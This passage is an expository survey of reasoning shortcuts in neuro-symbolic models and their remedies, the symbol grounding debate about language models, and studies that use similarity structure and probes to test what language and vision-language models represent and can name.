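Concept collapse is the share of possible concept combinations that the model never uses. The merged model uses two of the four combinations, so its score is 0.5. The model with exchanged concepts uses all four and scores zero, although it is wrong on half the pictures. A low collapse score therefore does not show that the concepts are right.

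Accuracy can also mislead when a concept is rare. If only 5% of pictures contain a pedestrian, a model that never reports one is right 95% of the time. Marconato and colleagues also recommend the F1 score, which combines the share of reported pedestrians that are real with the share of real pedestrians that the model reports. This model's F1 score would be zero. A confusion matrix counts how often the model labels each true concept as each possible concept, so it can show whether the model has swapped two concepts' names or given both the same name.

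In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a suite of tasks for studying shortcuts. Researchers can customise the tasks, which include arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles about coloured shapes, and driving decisions. The correct concepts always determine the correct label, so missing information cannot explain a model's wrong labels.

The suite also includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. It represents each possible map between true and learned concepts as a grid of zeros and ones and writes the conditions for correct labels as a logical formula. It estimates how many grids satisfy the formula, because an exact count would take too long for most realistic tasks. To keep the formula manageable, the program assumes that the extractor processes each object separately. The procedure by Takemura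 and colleagues only checks whether a task has any shortcuts.

When nobody has recorded the correct concepts, researchers can train several models and compare them. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the labels perfectly must agree on the concepts. Disagreement between well-trained models therefore suggests that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, since several networks may all learn the same shortcut if it is the easiest to learn.

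Benchmarks of this kind can prove that shortcuts occur in ordinary training and allow a fair comparison of remedies, but they cannot show how common shortcuts are in deployed systems. Researchers often choose or design the tasks because they permit shortcuts. The share of affected models also depends on the rules, the training data, the network and, as the SATNet bug showed, the code, so it would be misleading even if everyone reported it in the same way. Marconato and colleagues say that the frequency in real applications is difficult to gauge. An estimate would require a representative sample of deployed systems and people to annotate the concepts in their inputs. Such annotations are expensive, so most systems train without them and an audit is unlikely.

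Related failures occur when a language model supplies both the concepts and the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Stein and colleagues prompted models to extract symbols from a problem and write a program to solve it. The models sometimes invented poorly grounded symbols and still reached high accuracy. This resembles a shortcut, but no fixed set of rules caused the ambiguity, so the theorems about shortcuts do not apply directly.

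### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy gives training a reason to prefer the intended concepts, and they differ greatly in how much they require from the designer:

| Remedy | What it adds to training | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | The correct concepts for some examples | Annotation | Errors on combinations without annotations |
| Several tasks at once | More labels that depend on the same concepts | Labels for every task | Shortcuts that work for all the tasks |
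| Prototypes | A few annotated examples of each concept | A little annotation | Concepts that do not form separate groups |
| Reconstruction | Redrawing the input from its concepts | An additional network | Exchanged names |
| Entropy term | A reward for using all the concept values | Very little | Exchanged names and rare concepts |

#### Annotating the concepts

Concept supervision is the most direct remedy. In SATNet, leaked labels for the clues raised the share of clues that the model read correctly from 11.6% to 99.0%, and the share of puzzles it solved from zero to 66.5%. Sudoku may make the method look more effective than it is, however, because each clue is a separate picture of a single digit. An extractor that reads a whole scene at once can match every annotated combination of concepts and still be wrong about other combinations. In the worst case, every combination needs an annotation,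 and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

Reading each object separately reduces the amount of annotation needed, because a network that has learned to recognise a 4 can do so wherever a 4 appears. But this requires finding the objects first, which is easy for two digits side by side and much harder for a street scene, where a program has to draw a box around each pedestrian and may make mistakes. Designers can also use a large pretrained model to annotate the concepts, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts, and a new model trained on their annotations may learn the same mistakes.

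Prototypes need fewer annotations. A designer labels a few pictures of each concept, and the network calculates the centre of each group in its internal representation. It then gives a new picture the label of the nearest centre. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full concept supervision. The proof assumes that the concepts form separate groups in the network's representation. The clustering method for Sudoku made a similar assumption and failed when the groups were less than about 88% accurate. The assumption could be a serious limitation for street scenes, which are harder to group than handwritten digits.

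#### Adding tasks and rules

Training on several tasks requires no concept annotations, but the choice of tasks is important. For the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, training on addition alone leaves 59 shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider also asking whether the first digit is greater than the second. This rules out some shortcuts but not, for example, reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Counting all the maps that fit gives:

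| Tasks in training | Valid maps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 | 59 |
| Sum and comparison | 5 × 3 = 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The sum and product do not determine the order of the digits, but the comparison does. Adding only the comparison or only the product to the sum is not sufficient. This calculation identifies which maps fit perfectly, but it does not show how quickly a real network would learn the intended one.

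A designer can also add rules to the existing task. In the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights never appear together. A model that reads pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian is present at a green light. The rule prevents this error only if the training data include such scenes and the model learns what a green light is in some other way. Under the simplified stopping rule, the decision to stop doesn't depend on green lights, so the model could satisfy the new rule by never reporting one.

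Takemura and colleagues automate the search for extra rules with a program that finds the shortcuts in a task and adds constraints until only the intended map remains. Each constraint removes at least one shortcut, so a task with k shortcuts needs at most k constraints. The program may add more than necessary, because finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general. A constraint can be as simple as fixing the correct value of one symbol, which is a form of concept supervision. Designers also cannot alter some rules, such as addition, without changing the task.

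#### Remedies without further labels

Reconstruction penalises a network for merging two concepts but not for swapping their names. The method suits MNIST, where the digit accounts for most of the picture, but a network needs far more information than "pedestrian" and "red light" to redraw a street. Designers would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background, which again requires boxes or outlines.

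Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. It encourages the extractor to give the same concepts to two altered versions of one picture and different concepts to different pictures. The designer has to choose alterations that preserve the concept, such as shifting a 6 slightly to the left. Turning the 6 upside down would make it a 9.

An entropy term is even easier to add. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and the term rewards a model for spreading its concept values across a batch of examples. This discourages the model from using only a few values, but no proof shows that it reduces the number of shortcuts. A model that swaps two equally common concepts gets the same reward as one that identifies them correctly. If pedestrians are rare, the term may even lead the model to report more of them than there are.

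Combining remedies can help, particularly when one prevents concepts from merging and another matches them to their names. Reconstruction or contrastive learning might keep the concepts distinct, and a few annotated pictures could then show which name belongs to each. Some combinations conflict, such as smoothing and concept supervision. Smoothing keeps the extractor from assigning too high a probability to any concept, while concept supervision trains it to assign a high probability to the right one.

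### Models that are uncertain about their concepts

If a designer cannot remove every shortcut, the model can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models do this badly. A model that swaps its concepts of pedestrian and red light may be almost certain of both, because nothing in its training contradicted the swap. The model needs to express uncertainty about which symbol should stand for what, which can remain even when the picture is clear.

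The bears method, which Emanuele Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a group of concept extractors, known as an ensemble. The training rewards each extractor for correct labels and for differing from the others in its concepts. Suppose one extractor reads a street correctly and another exchanges pedestrians and red lights. For a picture with a pedestrian and no traffic light, their outputs are:

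| Extractor | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | "Green light" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0% | 0% | Stop |
| Exchanged | 0% | 100% | 0% | Stop |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0% | Stop |

The average is uncertain about the two concepts that the rule allows the model to confuse, but certain about the green light, on which the extractors agree. The decision does not change, because both extractors reach it. This result requires no concept annotations.

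However, the model must keep track of combinations of concepts. If it stored only the two averages and treated them as independent, it would assign a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the absence of both a pedestrian and a red light, and would drive on in a quarter of such cases. Many neuro-symbolic models assume independence because it speeds up their calculations. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Emile van Krieken and colleagues that, under most rules, this assumption prevents models from representing their uncertainty about shortcuts. An ensemble avoids the problem because each extractor supplies a complete combination that leads to the right decision.

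According to the overview, bears improved awareness of shortcuts on several tasks in experiments, and did so more than other common ways of estimating uncertainty. Ensembles of five to ten extractors were enough. This still requires training several networks, and the result depends on how varied they are. If they all confuse pedestrians with red lights in the same way, their averaged prediction will be wrong but still have high confidence.

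NeSyDM, a later method by van Krieken and colleagues, needs only one network. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with all concepts blank and fills them in over several steps, taking into account those already filled in. In the example, it might first fill in "pedestrian" as yes or no with equal probability. If the value is no, it can then fill in "red light" as yes, so that the combination still explains why the car should stop. Repeated runs produce both explanations about equally often and avoid the combination with neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

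Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matches or exceeds bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on data unlike the training data. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. But if two concepts can be swapped without conflicting with the rules or the training data, uncertainty alone is not enough to determine which is which.

An uncertain model can still be safer than a confident one. If an ambulance's model gives a 50% chance that a pedestrian is present, the ambulance could stop, even in an emergency. But the model would give the same chance when there was only a red light, so the ambulance would stop at every red light and lose the advantage of the emergency rule.

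To regain it, someone has to provide information that the labels lack. Using the model's uncertainty to choose which concepts a person annotates can reduce the amount needed. Marconato and colleagues report that this outperformed the usual method, which relies on the uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, because the ordinary model often gave high confidence to concepts it had wrong. In the example with two extractors, a single annotated picture of a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights would be enough to show which extractor to keep.

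## Similarity judgements as evidence about language models

A neuro-symbolic model has concepts and rules that its designer wrote down, so researchers can work out which assignments of concepts would fit. A large language model has no such concepts or rules. It is a neural network trained on text, which it receives as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors to predict the next token. During training, backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. No one ever shows the network a horse and tells it the word, and researchers disagree about whether anything connects its word "horse" to horses.

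### Words without contact with things

Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that nothing grounds the words of a model trained only on text. He now uses "direct grounding" for learning a name through trial, error and feedback, and "indirect grounding" for learning it from a description, as the robot in his zebra example does. Indirect grounding must start from directly grounded words. A text-only model has none, so definitions cannot ground its words either. The model can still tell a castaway which mushrooms are safe, as a book can, because she connects the words to the mushrooms herself.

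The best objection is that people also know a great deal about things they have never perceived. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, answers an anonymous correspondent who compares language models to blind people, who learn about colour from what sighted people tell them. He replies that a blind person grounds these descriptions in her own experience, not the sighted person's, because she has learned through touch, hearing and movement what many other words refer to. The model has no experience of this kind.

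This argument answers the comparison well, but its conclusion about models follows almost directly from Harnad's definition. He defines grounding as a connection that lets a speaker recognise and manipulate what her words refer to. A system that only receives and produces text can't do that, and no experiment on its answers could show that it can. The argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2023, because many current models receive images and some control robots.

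Predictions about what ungrounded models could not *say* have been less accurate. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts answering in their place. They expected it to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often give plausible answers to such questions.

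Harnad admits that he is surprised by how well the models do. One of his "hunches" about the reason is that a large enough body of text may resemble the world even though single words do not. The word "cat" is not shaped like a cat, but the pattern of what people do and don't say about cats, dogs and mats might preserve some of the relations between them. He calls this a kind of iconicity, though he doesn't test the idea. In his 1990 theory, icons make discrimination possible, so if he is right about text, a model with no senses could still be good at judging how alike things are.

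### Relying on other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree with Harnad that language models have no grounding, and argue that the models circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults a text and interprets it; on the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output.

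Their framework defines when the second route is reliable. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that every claim in it is also one that the texts support. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin fails the condition, and Floridi and colleagues call such failures hallucinations. A sound answer can still be false if the texts share an error.

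The framework also has an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, but none from the model to the world. Floridi and colleagues justify this difference by what people and models learn. Someone who learns that Paris is the capital of France may have visited the city, or may rely on others who have. The model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France". Its success depends on the writers having connected the words to the city.

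The missing arrow is an assumption, so the mathematics does not establish this conclusion. Soundness does not test it either, since a model with no grounding could give only sound answers and a well-grounded person could make claims that no reliable text supports. The argument depends on why the arrow is missing, which is harder to explain for models with cameras. Floridi and colleagues say that such models still process digital representations, not the world itself, but a person's brain also works on signals from the eyes. They answer that human perception involves a richer bodily engagement with the world and "experiential access" to it. This is a stronger requirement than Harnad's, since he did not make conscious experience a condition of grounding.

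### Connections that run through text

Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models can have referential grounding, which is whatever makes a representation about a particular thing in the world. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" and argue that this is the basic one. Linking a word to a sensory image does not provide referential grounding, because the image is another representation and something has to make the image about the world too.

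Some philosophical theories set two conditions for a brain state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have been selected, by evolution or learning, because it carries that information. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Certain neurons in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so their response is an error when there is no edge. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke wasn't selected to indicate fire.

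Text satisfies the first condition indirectly, since what people write about uranium and rainstorms depends partly on what those things are like. Most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to fine-tuning, the further training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. If this training rewards accurate answers, it favours internal states that carry accurate information about the world.

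*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects to this step, arguing that a model trained only on text represents which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects its representations towards what people believe. If most of the people rating answers think that red enrages bulls, a model that tracks their belief will get higher ratings than one that tracks how bulls behave. Where the raters are right, the two models give the same answers, so they get the same ratings.

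The objection is strongest where human opinion is the only standard of success, and weaker where something else checks the answers, such as a computer running a program the model has written. In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Some of these networks encode the position on the board, and changing that internal record changes the moves they predict. The rules of the game, not human opinion, determine which moves are legal. But a board game is much narrower than the range of things people talk about, and they are more tentative about grounding from text prediction alone.

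A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. On this theory, these states might represent something too. That is less absurd than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say that representation does not require a mind, consciousness or an understanding of language. They also suggest that a model's representations may divide the world in "alien" ways that do not match human concepts. A model could therefore have referential grounding and still fail the stricter definition of identification, which requires the intended concepts.

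### Meaning from relations between words

A fourth view is that symbols can get their meaning from other symbols. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning depends largely on its role among other concepts, and that language models capture such roles. This view fits some words well, such as "bachelor". Someone who knows that a bachelor is an unmarried man, and can draw the usual conclusions from that, seems to know what the word means even if they have never practised telling bachelors from married men.

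*Meaning and understanding in large language models* gives a different argument for a closer link between symbols and meaning. Even a program that shuffles symbols mechanically has to recognise which symbol each one is, and the article counts this as a minimal form of semantic content. But this shows only that the program can recognise shapes, which Harnad's symbol systems already do. Recognising the shape of the symbol "horse" doesn't connect it to horses.

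Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most serious objection to grounding symbols in symbols. Indefinitely many networks of representations could be internally coherent, so coherence does not show which one fits our world. Floridi and colleagues add that the roles of human concepts depend on perception and social practice, so a model that copies those roles has not acquired what gave them meaning.

The first objection can be roughly tested by checking how many ways a model's network of relations can be mapped onto the actual world. The relations would reveal a great deal about what the model's words stand for if only one mapping fitted, but little if many fitted equally well. Similarity judgements are convenient for this test because researchers can collect the same judgements from people and from models.

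### When similarities show which item is which

Suppose someone rates how different three colours look on a scale from 0 to 7. She gives red and orange a 2, red and blue a 7, and orange and blue a 6. A second person rates the same colours, but the experimenter has replaced their names with the letters X, Y and Z. The ratings are 2 for X and Z, 7 for Y and Z, and 6 for X and Y. The experimenter can recover all three names using only the ratings. The smallest difference is between X and Z, so these must be red and orange, and Y must be blue. Z differs more from blue than X does, so Z is red and X is orange.

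This works because the structure is asymmetric. If all three colours had differed from each other by 5, each of the six ways of assigning the names would have fitted perfectly. Larger structures can also be symmetric. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle can be rotated into any of twelve positions, and the circle can also be flipped, so 24 assignments of the names preserve every difference. Only one is correct, and as with the rotated names in rock-paper-scissors, it cannot be distinguished from the other 23 by the relations alone.

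Human colour space is less regular than an even circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so exchanging them would disturb their relations to white and black. A lopsided structure can therefore determine the names in principle. In practice, the irregularities have to be larger than the errors in the ratings. One way to measure the misfit of an assignment is to square the mismatch for each pair of colours and add up the results:

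| Assignment of the letters | Mismatch for red–orange, red–blue and orange–blue | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Z red, X orange, Y blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| X red, Z orange, Y blue | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Y red, X orange, Z blue | 4, 0, 4 | 32 |

Exchanging red with orange produces a mismatch of only 2, while exchanging red with blue produces one of 32. If the second person had accidentally reversed her 6 and 7, the wrong assignment of red and orange would have fitted perfectly. Matching is therefore most likely to fail where parts of a structure are nearly symmetrical.

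A best match also exists for any two sets of the same size, even if one contains colours and the other contains countries. The method assumes that both sets stand for the same things, which someone has to know in advance.

### Colour in language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models encode the structure of colour without having perceived it. They took single-word colour terms and the colour chips that people apply them to, and described the chips in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance roughly reflects how different two colours look. Using two measures of alignment, they found a significant correspondence between the arrangement of the chips and the arrangement of the models' representations of the words. The correspondence was better for warm colours than for cool ones,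 and part of the variation was related to how people use the words, such as how often a term appears in fixed combinations with other words.

This is evidence that text preserves some of the similarities between colours. But Abdou and colleagues specified which word belonged to which chips. They tested whether the two arrangements agree given that matching, not whether the matching could be worked out from the arrangements.

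As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's experiment in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022) gave models examples of colour terms with their RGB codes, then asked for the codes of other terms. An RGB code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, so the code for "red" is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3, the largest model tested, did well, but it may have remembered some answers because web pages contain many lists of colour names and codes.

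Their experiment with directions is harder to explain in this way. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". After examples of a few directions, GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could apply others it had not been shown, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid. A set of compass directions is symmetrical, so the relations between them cannot show which one is north. The examples fixed the orientation, and the model could then use the relations to work out the other directions.

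Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, supplied no colour names. They had similarity ratings for pairs of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same 4,278 pairs five times, on a scale from 0 to 7, and averaged the results.

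They then searched for the matching between people's colours and a model's colours that best preserved the ratings. The quantity to minimise was

∑ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

Here Dᵢⱼ is how dissimilar colours i and j look to people, and D′ₖₗ is how dissimilar the model rates colours k and l. Γᵢₖ is the weight the matching gives to pairing the people's colour i with the model's colour k. The sum is large if the matching pairs two colours that people find very different with two that the model rates as alike. It works like the squared mismatches for three colours, except that one colour can be matched partly with several others.

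No known method is certain to find the best matching among 93 colours, so Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest sum. Only then did they use the colours' identities, to count how many the search had matched correctly. Guessing would get about one right. For comparison, they also calculated distances between the colours in RGB and in LAB, another name for CIELAB:

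| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of the ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% (85 of 93) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% (11 of 93) |
| LAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% (4 of 93) |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% (5 of 93) |

LAB's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, but their matching rates are very different. A model can get a fairly high correlation just by rating blues as unlike reds, whereas matching succeeds only if the finer differences are right too. Matching can also exaggerate small differences between models, because matching a green with a similar green counts as a failure just as much as matching it with purple. GPT-3.5's colours, for example, were mostly matched with neighbouring ones.

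GPT-4's result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about what a model can learn from words alone. Kawakita and colleagues presented the colours as hex codes, which are RGB values in another notation, so the model received a physical description of each colour. RGB distances matched only five colours, so the model did not simply calculate distances between the codes. It might have used a better formula, or worked out each colour's usual name and relied on what people have written about it. GPT-4's training may also have included images. A version that received patches of colour instead of codes gave similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

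The matching rate does not measure grounding, as another comparison in the study shows. When Kawakita and colleagues matched colour-blind participants with those who had typical vision, only 7.5% of the colours matched correctly. Yet colour-blind people see the things they describe, and many of their colour words are grounded by any of the definitions above. GPT-4 did far better because its ratings had nearly the same structure as those of typical viewers, but the matching rate does not show how it came to have that structure.

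### Matching pictures with words

Colour has few dimensions, and people have written a lot about it. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers tried to match a wider range of categories, such as dogs and trucks. They took one network trained on images and another trained on text, and got one representation of each category from each network. They then looked for the assignment of words to groups of pictures that best preserved the similarities between categories, without using any captioned or labelled pictures.

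The number of possible assignments grows so quickly with the number of categories that checking them all soon becomes impossible. Schnaus and colleagues developed a search method that found better solutions than earlier methods. It often recovered correct matches across four datasets and many combinations of networks. They also built a classifier that named pictures better than chance without being given any named examples.

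The method did not work for every set of categories. Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to choose sets on which matching was likely to succeed, so their best results do not show how well the method would work on sets chosen for other reasons. Failures are likely wherever the pattern of similarities is nearly symmetrical. Cats and dogs are similar to each other and about equally unlike trucks and aeroplanes, so swapping their names changes the overall fit very little. Harnad's horses and mules would probably be even harder to match correctly, and such cases matter most for identification.

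Rishi Jha and colleagues obtained more precise matches in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), but mostly between one text model and another. An embedding is the vector a model produces for a whole piece of text. Their method learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without being given embeddings of the same text from both. It trains the translated vectors to resemble the second model's own embeddings and to roughly match the originals when translated back. For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means an identical direction. The method could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without error.

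The translations were less accurate for CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. This suggests that agreement between text models is easier to find than agreement between text and images. Two text models can agree because they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is connected to the world. A match between a text model and a network trained only on images is better evidence, because their similarity is more likely to come from the things people photographed and wrote about.

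### Who does the identifying

In the colour experiment, GPT-4 received two codes at a time and rated their similarity with a number. This is close to discrimination in Harnad's sense, although he had in mind comparing sensory inputs, not codes. GPT-4 never had to identify which of the 93 human colours corresponded to which of its own. The researchers did that by assembling its ratings into a structure, using a separate program to align this structure with the human one, and checking the result against the colours' identities.

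The result nevertheless qualifies Harnad's argument about comparing and naming. Comparing two inputs does not supply a name for either, as he argued, but a complete set of comparisons can supply names for all the inputs if the pattern of similarities has no symmetries and someone has a second set in which the names are already known. Armstrong's reader needed a short bilingual text to translate the encyclopaedia in Linear A. With a rich enough structure of similarities, she might manage without that text, though she would still need her own language and would have to do the translation herself.

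The classifier built by Schnaus and colleagues is a different case because the alignment is part of the system. It assigns a new picture to a group and produces the word matched to that group. To the extent that it is accurate, it identifies things in Harnad's sense. Because its words are ordinary English, it also comes closer to the stricter definition than a system that gives each group an arbitrary label. But this identification requires an image network, a text network and a matching program. The text network contributes a structure of similarities and cannot apply words to pictures without the other two parts.

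## Probes of what models represent and what they can name

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture in words because training joins its image network to its language model. It doesn't need a separate matching program, unlike the classifier built by Schnaus and colleagues. Researchers can compare the model's answers with its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes the picture. The activations often contain information that the answers lack.

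### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. To make one for horses, a researcher takes four steps:

1. She runs the model on many pictures and records the activations at one layer, leaving the model unchanged.
2. She labels each picture "horse" or "not a horse".
3. She fits a weight to each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for horses and low for everything else.
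4. She tests the probe on new pictures.

A linear probe takes d activations, a₁ to a_d, calculates s = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d + b, and usually converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Because it has a weight for each activation plus the constant b, a probe on 4,096 activations can generally fit any labels given to 4,097 pictures, even random ones.

If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the activations differ between horses and other things, but the difference need not concern horses. If every horse in the collection stands on grass and every mule stands in a stable, a probe that detects grass will pass the test. The model also may not use the difference, since the researcher chose the probe's weights and the model's later layers may ignore that combination of activations.

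A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five concepts on which a vision-language model answered at least 93% of questions correctly, although no linear probe exceeded 67%. Three of them concerned a part of a person, such as the hair, which takes up little of the picture. The probes used an average over the whole object, which may have diluted the relevant information.

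In Harnad's terms, the probe does the identifying, because it learns a name from corrected examples and its weights act as the filter. This is an inference from his definitions, not a claim from the research on probes.

### Photographs that a model separates but does not name

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns patches of a picture into vectors, and a projector, which converts these into a form that the language model can process. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, compared the answers of such models with probes of their last layer. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose encoder comes from CLIP:

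| Photographs | Categories | Free answer | Best answering method | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (mixed) | 1,000 | 22.8% | 47.6% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 102 | 5.9% | 26.8% | 96.2% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.0% | 48.8% | 82.8% |
| Caltech (mixed) | 101 | 47.1% | 85.6% | 97.3% |

A free answer counted as correct only if it contained the dataset's own label, so the zero for cars probably reflects how the model phrased its answers as well as what it could recognise. The best method avoided this problem by calculating the probability the model gave each category name and adjusting for names that were probable even without the picture, but a large gap remained.

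The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled pictures of the test categories. Zhang and colleagues found that the models did better on categories whose names appeared more often in their training data. When the researchers trained only LLaVA's projector on labelled pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet reached 85.7%, about the same as a probe of CLIP. LLaVA therefore already had the information needed to tell the pictures apart, but had lacked training in their names.

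This fits Harnad's argument that being able to compare things is not enough to name them, although the connection is again an inference. Another result relates to his question "Compared to What?" LLaVA's accuracy was 46 percentage points below CLIP's when each picture had 100 candidate names, but only 6 points below when it had two, because two randomly chosen categories seldom resemble each other.

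A model can also fail to use what it knows about something because it doesn't link the picture to the name. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that models recalled only about half as many facts about something when they had to rely on its picture instead of its name. They call this a deficiency in grounding.

Part of multimodal models' original deficit in image classification came from the tests. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet pictures, allowing more than one correct label for each. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 68.7% to 76.7%, while the best conventional classifier stayed at 90%. Because that classifier is a separate system, the comparison does not show whether Qwen3-VL's own encoder holds information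 that its answers lack.

### Comparing without naming

A model might fail to name a flower because nobody taught it the name. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this explanation by using tasks that require no specialist names. In one task, a dot marks a point on an object and four lettered dots mark points on another picture. The model has to give the letter of the matching point, such as the left leg of a different animal.

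For most tasks, the researchers also read an answer directly from the encoder without training a probe. They compared the vector at the first dot with the vectors at the four others and chose the most similar. Only the depth task needed a trained component. With an encoder called DINOv2, the results were:

| Task | Encoder | Model's answer | Answer with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
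| Match points after a change of light or viewpoint | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match artistic styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The model did no better with the picture than without it on the three matching tasks with dots. Comparing vectors directly is closer to Harnad's discrimination than using a trained probe is, because it measures overall similarity without first learning which features matter.

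The test slightly favored the readout, because Fu and colleagues gave it the positions of the dots, while the model had to find the dots and match each one to its letter. But poor instructions do not seem to explain the gap, since adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. On most tasks, adjusting the language model helped more than adjusting the encoder or projector. Fu and colleagues found that the readout's comparisons still worked on vectors from the language model's layers, so most of the information was still there.

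Some vision-language models lose visual information that their encoders represent. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could read the positions of points in a chart from the encoders with 100% accuracy. Probe accuracy fell sharply within LLaVA-OneVision's language model and did not recover, but it stayed fairly high in InternVL3.

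### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The gap has nearly closed for some things that have familiar names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching task with newer models and separated points on parts with ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points on places without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. They also tested familiar shapes, such as stars, and randomly generated squiggles. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

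| Model and material | Comparison of internal vectors | Model's best answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts with names | 68.6% | 65.3% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts without names | 61.6% | 47.9% | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, parts with names | 56.7% | 46.7% | 10.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, parts without names | 51.1% | 34.4% | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar shapes | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
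| Qwen3-VL-8B, squiggles | 86.1% | 57.1% | 29.0 |

Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason in words before answering helped with the named parts but lowered its score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues report that models named the parts when they could and then matched the names. When shapes had no names, the models often described them incorrectly.

Teaching the model names for the squiggles narrowed the gap. The smallest Qwen3-VL model initially got 29.0% on squiggles. After learning a random string of characters as the name of each squiggle, it got 62.8%, and with ordinary nouns such as "cup" and "anchor" it got 86.0%. A copy trained directly on matching squiggles, without names, scored 99.3% on squiggles of the same complexity and over 90% on fairly simple mazes, which it had never encountered. Names therefore helped the model make the comparison but were not necessary for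 it.

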